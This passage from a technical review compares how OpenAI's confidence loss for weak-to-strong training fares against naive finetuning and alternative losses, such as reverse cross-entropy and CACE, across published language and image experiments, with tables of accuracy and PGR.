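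No published test of the confidence loss seems to exist for this pair or for any comparable gap. The later experiments on open models have stayed near EleutherAI's scale or below it. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes OpenAI's implementation of the loss as a baseline, with one pair of Qwen2.5 models and one pair of Llama models. The gaps in the table are rough estimates, calculated by applying EleutherAI's rule to each pairing.

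| Experiment | Supervisor → student (parameters) | Ratio of parameters | Estimated compute gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 0.5B → 8B | 16 | 2.4 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Qwen | 0.5B → 7B | 14 | 2.3 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Llama | 1B → 8B | 8 | 1.8 |
| Goel and colleagues | 1–3B → 7–9B | up to 9 | up to 1.9 |
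| Widest pair in OpenAI's code, no published result found | 0.12B → 72B | about 600 | about 5.5 |

The public test environment from Wen and colleagues does not widen the range of model sizes either, since its student has only 4 billion parameters and its supervisor has half a billion. An undated hobby project, *Weak-to-Strong Alignment for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, uses a more capable student, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its summary describes a replication of weak-to-strong training in general and does not mention the confidence loss.

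## The loss as a baseline in other groups' experiments

Several research groups have used the confidence loss as a baseline for their own methods. They train one student by naive finetuning, one with the confidence loss and one with the new method. They want the new method to perform best but have no stake in which of the other two does better, so their results are fairly impartial evidence on whether the confidence loss beats naive finetuning.

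The comparison can still be unfair, because the confidence loss has more settings to tune than naive finetuning. OpenAI chose its values for the GPT-4 family, and a group that copies them to other models may get worse results than the loss could give with tuning. Trying several settings and reporting only the best can bias the comparison in the loss's favor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) tried two maximum mixing weights with three warm-up lengths and reported the best outcome. If all six combinations are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 accuracy points, the best will look about 0.25 points better than it is. Some of the differences below are no larger than that.

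### One student, three supervisors

Two papers by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li of Alibaba together come close to a controlled experiment on the gap between supervisor and student. Both use Qwen-14B as the student, include SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA as yes-or-no tasks, and train for two passes through the data using OpenAI's released code with its default settings. The students trained on true labels reach the same accuracy in both papers. The papers differ in the supervisor, which is GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and Qwen-7B in Lang, Huang and Li (2025), *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

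GPT-2 and Qwen-14B are about 4.1 orders of magnitude apart in compute by EleutherAI's rule of thumb, much further than the models in most open experiments. The table gives PGR in percent for the first paper. The performance gap is the strong ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's, in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Gap | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | AdaptConf |
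|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 28.7 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 25.0 | 3.9 | −10.8 | −15.6 | −8.3 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 22.6 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 9.6 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 11.0 | 17.6 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 10.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 9.4 |

The confidence loss beats naive finetuning in four of the six comparisons, with an average gain of 6 PGR points. OpenAI's main reported gain was 30 to 55 points, depending on the baseline. The confidence loss does worse in the other two comparisons. The gap on CosmosQA with Qwen-1.8B is only 0.03 accuracy points, effectively a tie. The result on BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor is serious, because the student scores 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%.

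The product loss, which did poorly in OpenAI's preliminary tests, beats naive finetuning in five of the six comparisons here and often scores close to the confidence loss. AdaptConf, a variant for image models that computes the mixing weight separately for each example, does worse than naive finetuning in four of the six.

The BoolQ failure makes sense because the loss depends on the student being right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. On BoolQ, the naively trained student is only 1 point more accurate than GPT-2, so if the two disagree on a quarter of the items, the student is right in about 52% of those disagreements. On SciQ, the naive student is 13 points ahead of the same supervisor, and it is right in 72% of disagreements even if they disagree on 30% of the items. Qwen-14B reaches 90% on BoolQ with true labels, so it can do the task well, but GPT-2's labels evidently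 do not bring this ability out. The product loss and AdaptConf, which also rely on the student's own answers, fail on BoolQ too.

The tables have no standard deviations, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller differences would appear again in a rerun. SciQ's standard test set has 1,000 questions. If two students give different answers on a tenth of them, the choice of test questions alone produces a standard error of about 1 point in the difference between their accuracies. The 4.3-point gain with GPT-2 is much larger than that error, but the 1.4-point gain with Qwen-1.8B is only slightly larger. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

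The Alibaba researchers' own method scored highest in all six comparisons. They train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label averaged with the labels of similar questions. This replaces the fixed mixing weight with a separate decision for each question. Training the classifier requires true labels from another dataset, the science questions in ARC. The baselines didn't use these labels, which could explain part of the method's lead.

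### When the supervisor is half the student's size

In the debate paper, the supervisor has half as many parameters as the student, and the accuracy gap is only 2 to 4 points. The paper's new method has two copies of the larger model argue for opposite answers, and the supervisor trains on the questions together with these arguments. The next table shows, for both papers, how many accuracy points the student gained or lost with the confidence loss instead of naive finetuning.

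| Dataset | GPT-2 as supervisor | Qwen-1.8B as supervisor | Qwen-7B as supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated compute gap (orders of magnitude) | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SciQ | +4.3 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| BoolQ | −3.7 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| CosmosQA | +1.4 | −0.03 | −0.3 |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, the benefit shrinks as the supervisor gets closer in size to the student, and ends slightly below zero. Burns and colleagues reported the same pattern for the GPT-4 family, and here it appears in open models. Part of the decline occurs because there is less room for improvement. On SciQ, the loss raises PGR by about 15 points with both GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors, so it helps them about equally relative to the performance gap and stops helping only with Qwen-7B. Larger supervisors also give more accurate labels, and this design can't separate the effect of label accuracy from that of size.

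*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the confidence loss and the product loss as generally giving "a modest boost", but its own results do not support this. Average PGR over its four datasets is 40.2% for naive finetuning, 37.5% for the confidence loss and 36.8% for the product loss. The confidence loss does better than naive finetuning on BoolQ, worse on SciQ and CosmosQA, and the same on Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. The difference on SciQ may be a single test question. The researchers acknowledge that the small compute gap may have limited the benefit of both losses.

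The tie on the preference data is uninformative. The students trained naively and with the confidence loss both have a PGR of 35%, but the gap being recovered is only the two points between the supervisor's 48.8% and the strong ceiling's 50.8%. Guessing gives 50% on this balanced task, so neither the supervisor nor the ceiling model has learned anything useful.

### Text results from a second group

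The confidence loss did worse in text experiments by a team led from EPFL, a Swiss university. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* studies supervisors that must label unfamiliar data. In one task, the supervisor learns to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, then labels reviews by different customers. In another, it learns from Indian medical exam questions, then labels American ones. The team's own method trains several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. For comparison, the team ran the review task without a shift between the supervisor's data and the student's.

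The results are averages over three runs. Standard deviations are available for four of the seven rows.

| Supervisor → student | Task | Gap | Naive accuracy | Confidence loss accuracy | Naive PGR | Confidence loss PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 8B | Reviews, shifted | 4.0 | 68.60 ± 0.10 | 68.19 ± 0.18 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 7B | Reviews, shifted | 4.4 | 67.69 ± 0.15 | 67.12 ± 0.21 | 30.4 | 17.6 |
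| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 14B | Reviews, shifted | 9.3 | 70.97 | 70.82 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → Meditron 7B | Medical exams, shifted | 1.9 | 26.00 | 26.30 | 17.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → Meditron 70B | Medical exams, shifted | 10.7 | 27.57 | 27.54 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 1B → 8B | Reviews, no shift | 1.6 | 70.23 ± 0.04 | 70.02 ± 0.06 | 31.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 7B | Reviews, no shift | 1.7 | 68.61 ± 0.04 | 68.18 ± 0.18 | 52.6 | 27.4 |

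The confidence loss does worse than naive finetuning in six of the seven rows. These include both rows without a distribution shift, so unfamiliar data can't be the whole reason. The deficits are small, at most 0.57 accuracy points, but chance is unlikely to explain them all. In the four rows with standard deviations, the difference is roughly three to five standard errors if the runs were independent. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so any single row could be misleading, but the confidence loss does worse in all four.

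The only win comes from the medical exams, where the supervisor scores 25.7%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the supervisor's labels contain almost no information about the right answers. The 70-billion-parameter student was also trained on these labels. This student and supervisor have the widest estimated compute gap in the table, about 4.3 orders of magnitude, but they are a poor test of the loss at wide gaps because the student could learn so little about the task from the labels.

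Comparing the two Qwen students on shifted reviews is a better check on student size, since they share a supervisor. The confidence loss's deficit falls from 0.57 points with the smaller student to 0.15 with the larger one. OpenAI's results would predict a change in this direction, although the loss still doesn't help. The medical pair shows the opposite trend, as the confidence loss helps the 7B student slightly and hurts the 70B student very slightly.

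AdaptConf did worse than naive finetuning in all seven rows, and insufficient tuning doesn't obviously explain this. The EPFL team ran a grid search for every method, including AdaptConf and the other baselines, over the learning rate, the number of passes and each method's own settings, and chose the settings by their loss on a validation set.

### How a narrow gap magnifies PGR

Some of the deficits in the table look much worse in PGR than in accuracy. When two students share a supervisor and a ceiling, the difference in their PGR is

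$$\Delta\text{PGR} = \frac{\Delta\text{accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

For the Llama pair without a shift, the supervisor scores 69.74% and the ceiling 71.33%, a gap of 1.59 points. The confidence loss lowers accuracy by 0.21 points, which lowers PGR by about 13 points ($0.21/1.59 \approx 0.13$). On SciQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, where the gap is 28.7 points, the same drop in accuracy would lower PGR by 0.7 points.

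The division magnifies random error in the same way. The confidence loss's standard deviation in this row, 0.06 accuracy points, becomes almost 4 PGR points. Errors in the two reference models also affect PGR. If the ceiling had been 0.2 points lower, the naive student's PGR would have risen from 31% to 35% with no change in the student.

Averaging PGR across narrow and wide gaps is therefore risky. One of the EPFL team's other baselines, which combines several supervisors, scored 63.2% on the Qwen pair without a shift, 4.5 points below the supervisor. Because the gap was only 1.7 points, its PGR was −263%. One such result would outweigh moderate gains on a dozen other datasets. Counts of wins and losses avoid this problem, so they can be compared across studies even when PGR values can't.

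### Images: a clear gain on ImageNet

The EPFL team also tested image classification. The supervisor was AlexNet, and the student was a classifier on top of DINO ViT-B/8, a much stronger pretrained vision model. ImageNet was the task without a shift. The other three datasets contain wildlife photographs from different camera locations (iWildCam), tissue scans from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from different periods (FMoW). The next table gives mean accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations.

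| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Strong ceiling | Naive PGR | Confidence loss PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.90 | 66.83 ± 0.10 | 68.26 ± 0.12 | 74.49 | 61.0 | 68.1 |
| iWildCam | 43.83 | 46.82 ± 1.56 | 47.97 ± 2.42 | 94.76 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.90 | 67.83 ± 2.41 | 68.90 ± 2.67 | 97.93 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| FMoW | 26.18 | 25.68 ± 1.42 | 24.75 ± 1.52 | 59.72 | −1.3 | −4.0 |

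The gain on ImageNet is the most secure result for the loss in any of these studies. At 1.43 points, it is almost 30 times its standard error. The other three differences are between 0.9 and 1.4 standard errors, so on this evidence alone they could all be noise. (A comparison that matched each pair of runs by supervisor might be more precise.)

The team ran two further experiments on the shifted datasets, one with supervisors of different architectures and the other with supervisors trained on different parts of the data. The confidence loss again helped slightly on Camelyon17, by 0.5 and 0.6 points, and again hurt on FMoW, by 1.7 and 0.7 points. On iWildCam it lost 3.7 points in the first experiment and gained 1.9 in the second. The iWildCam result therefore seems to depend on the supervisor, while the harm on FMoW looks real. FMoW is also the only one of the four datasets where the naive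 student did worse than its supervisor in the main experiment, which leaves little in the student's predictions worth reinforcing with the confidence loss.

The team trained more pairs of models and reported their PGR averaged over the classification tasks. The split between text and images is complete:

| Supervisor → student | Type | Naive PGR | Confidence loss PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → Qwen2.5 7B | Text | 29.5 | 29.4 |
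| GPT-2 → Qwen2.5 0.5B | Text | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 → Llama 8B | Text | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-2 → Llama 1B | Text | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| ResNet18 → DINO ViT-S/8 | Images | 20.2 | 26.3 |
| ResNet18 → DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Images | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| SqueezeNet → DINO ViT-S/8 | Images | 14.2 | 17.7 |
| SqueezeNet → DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Images | 14.3 | 22.3 |

GPT-2 has about a sixtieth of the parameters of the 7B and 8B students, a compute gap of roughly 3.5 orders of magnitude by EleutherAI's rule. Even with GPT-2, the loss did not beat naive finetuning. These averages include tasks with narrow gaps, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little.

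### Small students and low mixing weights

The mixing weight could partly explain weak results on smaller models. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether fairness, robustness and privacy carry over from a supervisor to its student. Its experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, mostly with a 14-million-parameter supervisor and a 410-million-parameter student. The paper presents most results as plots and does not report PGR.

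Performance tended to get worse as the maximum mixing weight rose from 0 towards 1. The chosen values were between 0.1 and 0.3, well below OpenAI's 0.5. For inputs that an attacker had manipulated, 0.1 gave the best accuracy on both the original and the altered text. If this holds for other small students, the default of 0.5 is too high for them, and groups that use it will underestimate how well the loss works. But if performance declines as soon as the weight rises above 0, naive finetuning, which is equivalent to a weight of 0, would be the best choice.

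At these low weights, the loss was at least harmless in some tests. In sentiment classification on unfamiliar writing styles, students reached about 75% with or without it when the supervisor had been trained for robustness and scored 72%. When both supervisor and student had extra training terms for fairness or for resistance to manipulated inputs, students trained with the confidence loss scored better on those two properties than naive students did. OpenAI had reported a different benefit, which was that the loss helped students recover more of the ordinary accuracy gap.

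Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested a student with 6.9 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as its supervisor, and found similar trends for fairness and robustness. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the compute gap between the two is about 2.7 orders of magnitude, half the 5.4 that EleutherAI's rule would give. This gap is below the range of OpenAI's headline comparison.

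### Wins, losses and what could explain them

The next table counts wins against naive finetuning in the main experiments that report accuracies. It leaves out the EPFL team's additional pairs and supervisors, which reuse the same tasks.

| Experiment | Estimated compute gap (orders of magnitude) | Accuracy gap (points) | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 | 4.1 | 23–29 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
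| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Qwen-1.8B | 1.8 | 10–11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 0.6 | 2–4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, text | 1.8–4.3 | 2–11 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, images | not estimated | 20–51 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

That makes 9 wins, 11 losses and a tie, or 6 wins, 10 losses and a tie on text alone. EleutherAI's rerun was much more favorable, with 16 wins out of 21. The counts do not justify a combined significance test, because many comparisons share a dataset, a supervisor or a student.

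The size of the compute gap could explain the decline on SciQ and CosmosQA as the supervisor grows, but not the failure on BoolQ with GPT-2 or the lack of any benefit when GPT-2 supervised the EPFL team's larger students.

The size of the naive student's lead over its supervisor fits the results better. The table below sorts the same 21 comparisons by that lead.

| Naive student's lead over its supervisor | Wins | Losses | Ties |
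|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 points | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 points | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Less than 1 point | 2 | 6 | 1 |

One would expect this pattern if the loss amplifies whatever advantage the student already has. Random error is unlikely to have created it. A naive student that scores well by luck has a larger lead but is also harder for the confidence loss to beat, so luck would push the results in the opposite direction. However, the cut-offs are arbitrary, and there are only 21 comparisons, which overlap. Measuring the lead also requires true labels.

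The remaining differences between the two groups are harder to separate. The Alibaba researchers finetuned the student with OpenAI's defaults, while the EPFL paper describes training only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. The image experiments clearly worked this way, because they reused stored outputs of the frozen model. Each text run took about an hour on eight GPUs, which is also consistent with training the whole model. Training only a linear classifier, like EleutherAI's low-rank updates, might make the student copy fewer of the weak model's errors, leaving the confidence loss less to correct. But freezing the model is not enough to make the loss fail, since the loss helped most clearly on ImageNet, where only the classifier was trained, and OpenAI's first positive results also came from linear probing.

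The tasks also differ in how many possible answers they have. All of the Alibaba tasks have two, while the EPFL text tasks have several, so the batch threshold does not apply directly to the EPFL tasks. This difference can't be decisive either, because ImageNet has a thousand classes.

Even students trained on true labels get only about 70% to 75% of star ratings right, probably because customers who write similar reviews often give different ratings. The confidence loss may suit this task poorly because it pushes the student towards a definite answer even when the review doesn't determine one. None of these experiments tests this explanation. Running the review task and SciQ with the same models, trained layers and mixing weight would show whether the task or the training method is responsible.

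## Changed formulas and settings in language models

OpenAI's confidence loss adds the student's own answer to the training target but keeps the ordinary penalty for departing from the weak label. In two 2025 papers, researchers at Renmin University of China reversed that penalty by swapping the student's prediction and the weak label in the cross-entropy, so the student responds less to labels the supervisor was unsure of. The first paper combines the reversed penalty with OpenAI's confidence term, and the second uses it to build an alternative to the confidence loss.

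### Reversing the cross-entropy

In ordinary cross-entropy, the weak label multiplies the logarithms of the student's probabilities. Reverse cross-entropy takes the logarithms of the weak label instead:

$$\text{RCE}(f, f_w) = -f\log f_w - (1-f)\log(1-f_w)$$

Its gradient on the student's logit is

$$f(1-f)\,\log\frac{1-f_w}{f_w}$$

With a student output of 0.8 and a weak label of 0.3, this gives $0.8 \times 0.2 \times \log(0.7/0.3) \approx +0.14$, compared with +0.5 for ordinary cross-entropy. The student still moves towards "no", but less than a third as strongly.

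The logarithm in the gradient is zero when the weak label is 0.5, so that label does not pull the student's prediction in either direction. Ordinary cross-entropy would pull a prediction of 0.8 down towards 0.5, although a label of 0.5 contains no information about the right answer. The table shows how the pull on a prediction of 0.8 grows as the supervisor becomes more confident in "no".

| Weak label | Ordinary cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
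|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.22 |
| 0.3 | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.36 |
| 0.1 | +0.70 | +0.35 | +0.57 |
| 0.01 | +0.79 | +0.74 | +0.96 |

The last column is for a close relative. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the ordinary direction it differs from cross-entropy only by the entropy of the weak label, which the student can't change, so the two produce identical gradients. In the reverse direction the difference is the entropy of the student's own output:

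$$\text{KL}(f \,\|\, f_w) = \text{RCE}(f, f_w) - H(f)$$

Reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the weak label exactly, so a label of 0.5 still trains the student towards 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is certain of whichever answer the supervisor rates more likely. With a weak label of 0.3, ordinary cross-entropy and reverse KL are both lowest when the student predicts 0.3, while reverse cross-entropy keeps falling as the student's prediction approaches 0.

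Reverse cross-entropy therefore rewards certainty even without a confidence term, but it favors the supervisor's preferred answer. The confidence loss favors the student's own.

Reverse cross-entropy also resembles the product loss that OpenAI tried and set aside. With a weak label of 0.3 and student outputs of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.99, its gradients are +0.21, +0.14 and +0.01, close to those of the product loss. Both losses have very small gradients when the weak label is near 0.5 or the student is confident, so results with one give some indication of how the other will behave.

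The reversal works only with soft labels. A weak label of exactly 0 or 1 would make the penalty infinite, because the loss would include the logarithm of zero. For the same reason, a combined loss can reverse the weak-label term but not the term for the student's hardened prediction.

### The reversed penalty with a confidence term

The first Renmin paper, from February 2025, tested the confidence term with each direction of the weak-label penalty. It used four sizes of GPT-2, in six pairings, on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired chatbot replies from which the model has to pick the more harmless one. Each student made one training pass through 4,000 comparisons, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

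They set the mixing weight to 0.2 instead of OpenAI's 0.5 because their batches had only 16 comparisons each. Small batches do make OpenAI's batch threshold less reliable. Even for a student that ranks every item of a balanced dataset correctly, the threshold misclassifies an average of 7.0% of items in batches of 32 and 9.8% in batches of 16. A lower mixing weight reduces the effect of these errors.

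At this weight and a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary version pushes the example student down with a gradient of +0.36. Reversing the weak-label term reduces the gradient to about +0.07, so the student's own answer has much more influence even though the mixing weight is the same.

The researchers report a modest improvement from adding the confidence term to ordinary cross-entropy. The version with reverse cross-entropy consistently did better than the one with ordinary cross-entropy. Both findings come from bar charts whose accuracy axis runs from 92% to 98%, so there was little room for a large gain. The test also covers only one dataset and one old model family.

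The researchers examined the reversal more widely without the confidence term. Across 12 settings, reverse KL always beat ordinary KL, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the ordinary kind in 10. On CAI-Harmless with larger Qwen2.5 models, reverse cross-entropy gained between 0.2 and 0.7 points:

| Supervisor → student | Ordinary cross-entropy | Ordinary KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
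|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 7B | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.36 | 95.28 |
| 3B → 14B | 95.90 | 95.70 | 96.10 | 95.80 |
| 7B → 14B | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.82 | 96.51 |

Ordinary cross-entropy and ordinary KL (the first two columns) have the same gradients, so any difference between their results must come from the training runs, not the loss. Their results differ by up to 0.32 points. The 0.7-point gain for the last pair is about twice that, but the 0.2-point gain for the middle pair could easily be noise.

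The reversal helped much more in some tests with deliberately corrupted labels. With 40% of the weak labels swapped, GPT-2 medium scored 72.8% with ordinary cross-entropy and 81.8% with reverse cross-entropy, while GPT-2 large gained only about 1 point. Each figure comes from a single run. Discounting unsure labels can't explain this benefit, because swapping turns a confident label into an equally confident wrong one. A likelier explanation is the factor $f(1-f)$ in the gradient, which protects a student that is already confident in the right answer.

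Reverse KL also did well in Alibaba's yes-or-no experiments. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that it beat naive finetuning in all six comparisons, including the one on BoolQ where the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor.

### Switching by the supervisor's confidence

The second Renmin paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, uses reverse cross-entropy only where the supervisor is unsure. Its confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, or CACE, is

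$$L_{\text{CACE}} = \begin{cases}\text{RCE}(f, f_w) & \text{if the weak label's confidence is below } c\\ \text{CE}(f, f_w) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For two classes, confidence is the distance of the weak label from 0.5, so a label of 0.3 has a confidence of 0.2. For $K$ classes, the paper uses

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H(f_w)}{\log K}$$

where $H(f_w)$ is the entropy of the supervisor's probabilities. The result is 0 when the supervisor considers all classes equally likely and 1 when it is certain of one. With four classes and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the confidence is about 0.32.

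The paper sets the cut-off $c$ before the student starts training, so that a chosen share of the weak labels falls below it. It tries shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Because this rule depends only on the ranking of the labels, the two confidence measures would select the same examples for yes-or-no tasks.

Unlike OpenAI's loss, CACE never uses the student's hardened prediction. Suppose a weak label of 0.45 falls below the cut-off, so CACE switches from ordinary to reverse cross-entropy. If the student's output is 0.8, the switch reduces the gradient from +0.35 to +0.03, so the student's answer changes little. If the output is 0.5, both losses start with a gradient of about +0.05. Ordinary cross-entropy would stop lowering the output at 0.45, but reverse cross-entropy keeps lowering it towards 0, a definite "no".

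The paper uses the reverse loss on unsure labels mainly because it keeps working when labels are close to 0.5. To test this, the researchers moved every weak label closer to 0.5 without changing which answer it favored. At the most extreme setting, a label of 0.3 would become 0.4998. Accuracy fell quickly under ordinary cross-entropy as the labels approached 0.5 but stayed high under reverse cross-entropy. The reverse gradients were smaller but more consistent in direction, and they moved the student further from its starting weights. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, which helps small but steady gradients have an effect.

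The paper's theory supports rewarding confidence more generally. The paper derives an upper bound on the student's error that includes the entropy of the student's output. Making the student more certain lowers the bound if the other terms stay the same, but those terms may change, since a student can also become certain of wrong answers.

A second rival, symmetric cross-entropy, comes from earlier work on noisy labels. It adds the two directions together for every example:

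$$L_{\text{SL}} = \lambda_1\,\text{RCE}(f, f_w) + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}(f, f_w)$$

The paper tests five pairs of weights, from ten times as much weight on the reverse term to ten times as much on the ordinary term. An undecided label still influences training through the ordinary term, but its influence is smaller relative to that of confident labels.

### How the rivals compare with the confidence loss

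The researchers compared all these losses on two preference datasets and on Amazon reviews labeled positive or negative. The second preference dataset, HH-RLHF, contains human choices between chatbot replies, which the researchers used to train models to be helpful or harmless. The students were GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to ordinary cross-entropy, in percentage points, and, in parentheses, the number of pairings that improved.

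| Dataset | Pairings | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss | CACE | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | −0.3 (1) | −0.1 (1) | +0.3 (6) | +0.1 (4) |
| HH-RLHF | 6 | +0.7 (6) | +0.6 (6) | +1.0 (6) | +1.3 (6) |
| Amazon reviews | 3 | +0.4 (2) | +0.5 (3) | +0.8 (3) | +0.7 (3) |

CACE beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 15 pairings and the confidence loss in 14. Symmetric cross-entropy beat the confidence loss in 12 and tied with it in two. Most margins were well under a point. The comparison doesn't include strong ceilings, so it doesn't show what share of the performance gap each loss recovered.

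The paper reports only the best result for each loss with adjustable settings, chosen from four settings for CACE, five for symmetric cross-entropy and six combinations for the confidence loss. Ordinary and reverse cross-entropy have no such settings. This selection could account for several of the smallest gains over ordinary cross-entropy, including CACE's gain of 0.03 points for one GPT-2 pair on HH-RLHF. It can't easily explain CACE's lead over the confidence loss, since the confidence loss's result was chosen from more options.

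One of the largest gains was on HH-RLHF with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, where CACE raised the 14B student from 66.0% to 69.2%. But with ordinary training, that student had scored 2.4 points below the 7B student with the same supervisor, so the new loss may partly be correcting an unusually bad run.

A more serious problem is that the paper's printed formula for the confidence loss applies the warm-up to the weight on the weak label, which rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.5 or 0.75. OpenAI's warm-up instead raises the weight on the student's own prediction. Under the printed formula, the student would start by training entirely on its own hardened predictions, which are noise at that stage. This may only be an error in the description, but if the experiments used this formula, CACE was compared with a weakened version of OpenAI's loss.

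Reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss gave very similar results. In all 12 preference pairings, either both beat ordinary cross-entropy or both lost to it. They share a baseline, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would make both look good. But they may also help for the same reason, since both push the student towards definite answers. This seems more useful on HH-RLHF, where students score 66% to 71%, than on CAI-Harmless, where they score above 92%.

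Reversing the loss for every label can be risky, however. Reverse cross-entropy lost 0.5 to 1.1 points with the three Qwen pairs on CAI-Harmless, although it had produced gains on the same dataset with the newer Qwen2.5 models in the first Renmin paper. It also did very badly on ImageNet, where one student's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 54.6%. With a thousand classes, the student's initial probability for any one class is tiny, and the reverse gradient is proportional to that probability, so learning probably starts very slowly. CACE, which reverses the loss only for the least confident labels, reached 70.0% with the same student.

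### Settings that differ between studies

Groups that test the confidence loss often use the same formula with different settings. The table below compares the language-model experiments whose settings are clearest.

| Experiment | Maximum α | Warm-up | Share hardened to "yes" | Batch size | Finetuning | Passes through data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students | linear over first 20% | half of each batch | 32 | full | 2 |
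| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with OpenAI's code | 0.5 | up to 0.05 over first 10%, then a jump | average weak label in the batch | 32 | full | 2 |
| EleutherAI | 0.5 | not stated | about half, using the median of the last 32 predictions | 32 | low-rank | up to 3 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | best of 0.5 and 0.75, on the weak label as printed | best of 20%, 50% and 100% | half of each batch | 16 for preferences, 32 otherwise | full | 1 for preferences, 2 otherwise |

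The mixing weight is the most plausible cause of different results, because it controls how far the student can depart from its supervisor's labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues settled on much lower values for their small Pythia students. *Vision Superalignment* (2024), which studies image models, also notes that the weight needs manual tuning and that its effect varies with the context.

The two Renmin papers nearly allow a direct comparison of mixing weights, since both train GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless with the same batch size and learning rate. The first used a weight of 0.2 and found a modest benefit. The second used higher maximum weights and found one gain and two small losses, averaging about +0.1 points. These similar results give no clear sign that a high weight does harm. But the second paper's choice of the best of six combinations, or the uncertainty about its formula, could hide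 such harm.

None of these language experiments varies only the mixing weight for a large student with a much weaker supervisor, the case where OpenAI reported its largest gains.

The two OpenAI warm-ups give the student's own answer almost the same total influence, though their schedules look very different. With a maximum of 0.5, the mixing weight averages 0.45 over training under the paper's schedule and about 0.453 under the code's. The schedules could differ in effect if the first few hundred examples matter a great deal, because the code's jump gives the student less time to learn the task before its own predictions count fully. A warm-up over all of training is a much larger change, since it lowers the average weight to 0.25. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* tried this but did not publish the result separately, and no study has isolated the effect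 of the warm-up.

The threshold rule is less likely to matter on balanced data, as Burns and colleagues found that their balancing usually had little effect. It could matter a lot for preference data if the better reply always comes first in each pair. The correct answer would then always be "yes", and hardening half of each batch to "no" would reinforce many errors. Shuffling the order within each pair avoids this. Batch size affects the loss mainly through the same rule. Batches of 16 add hardening errors on about 3% of items, which seems too few to turn a large improvement into a decline.

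Low-rank finetuning also seems unlikely to explain EleutherAI's small effect. The confidence loss won more often in EleutherAI's rerun than in most of the experiments that trained all the weights. But these experiments also used different models and datasets, and no published study compares low-rank and full finetuning of the same student with the confidence loss.

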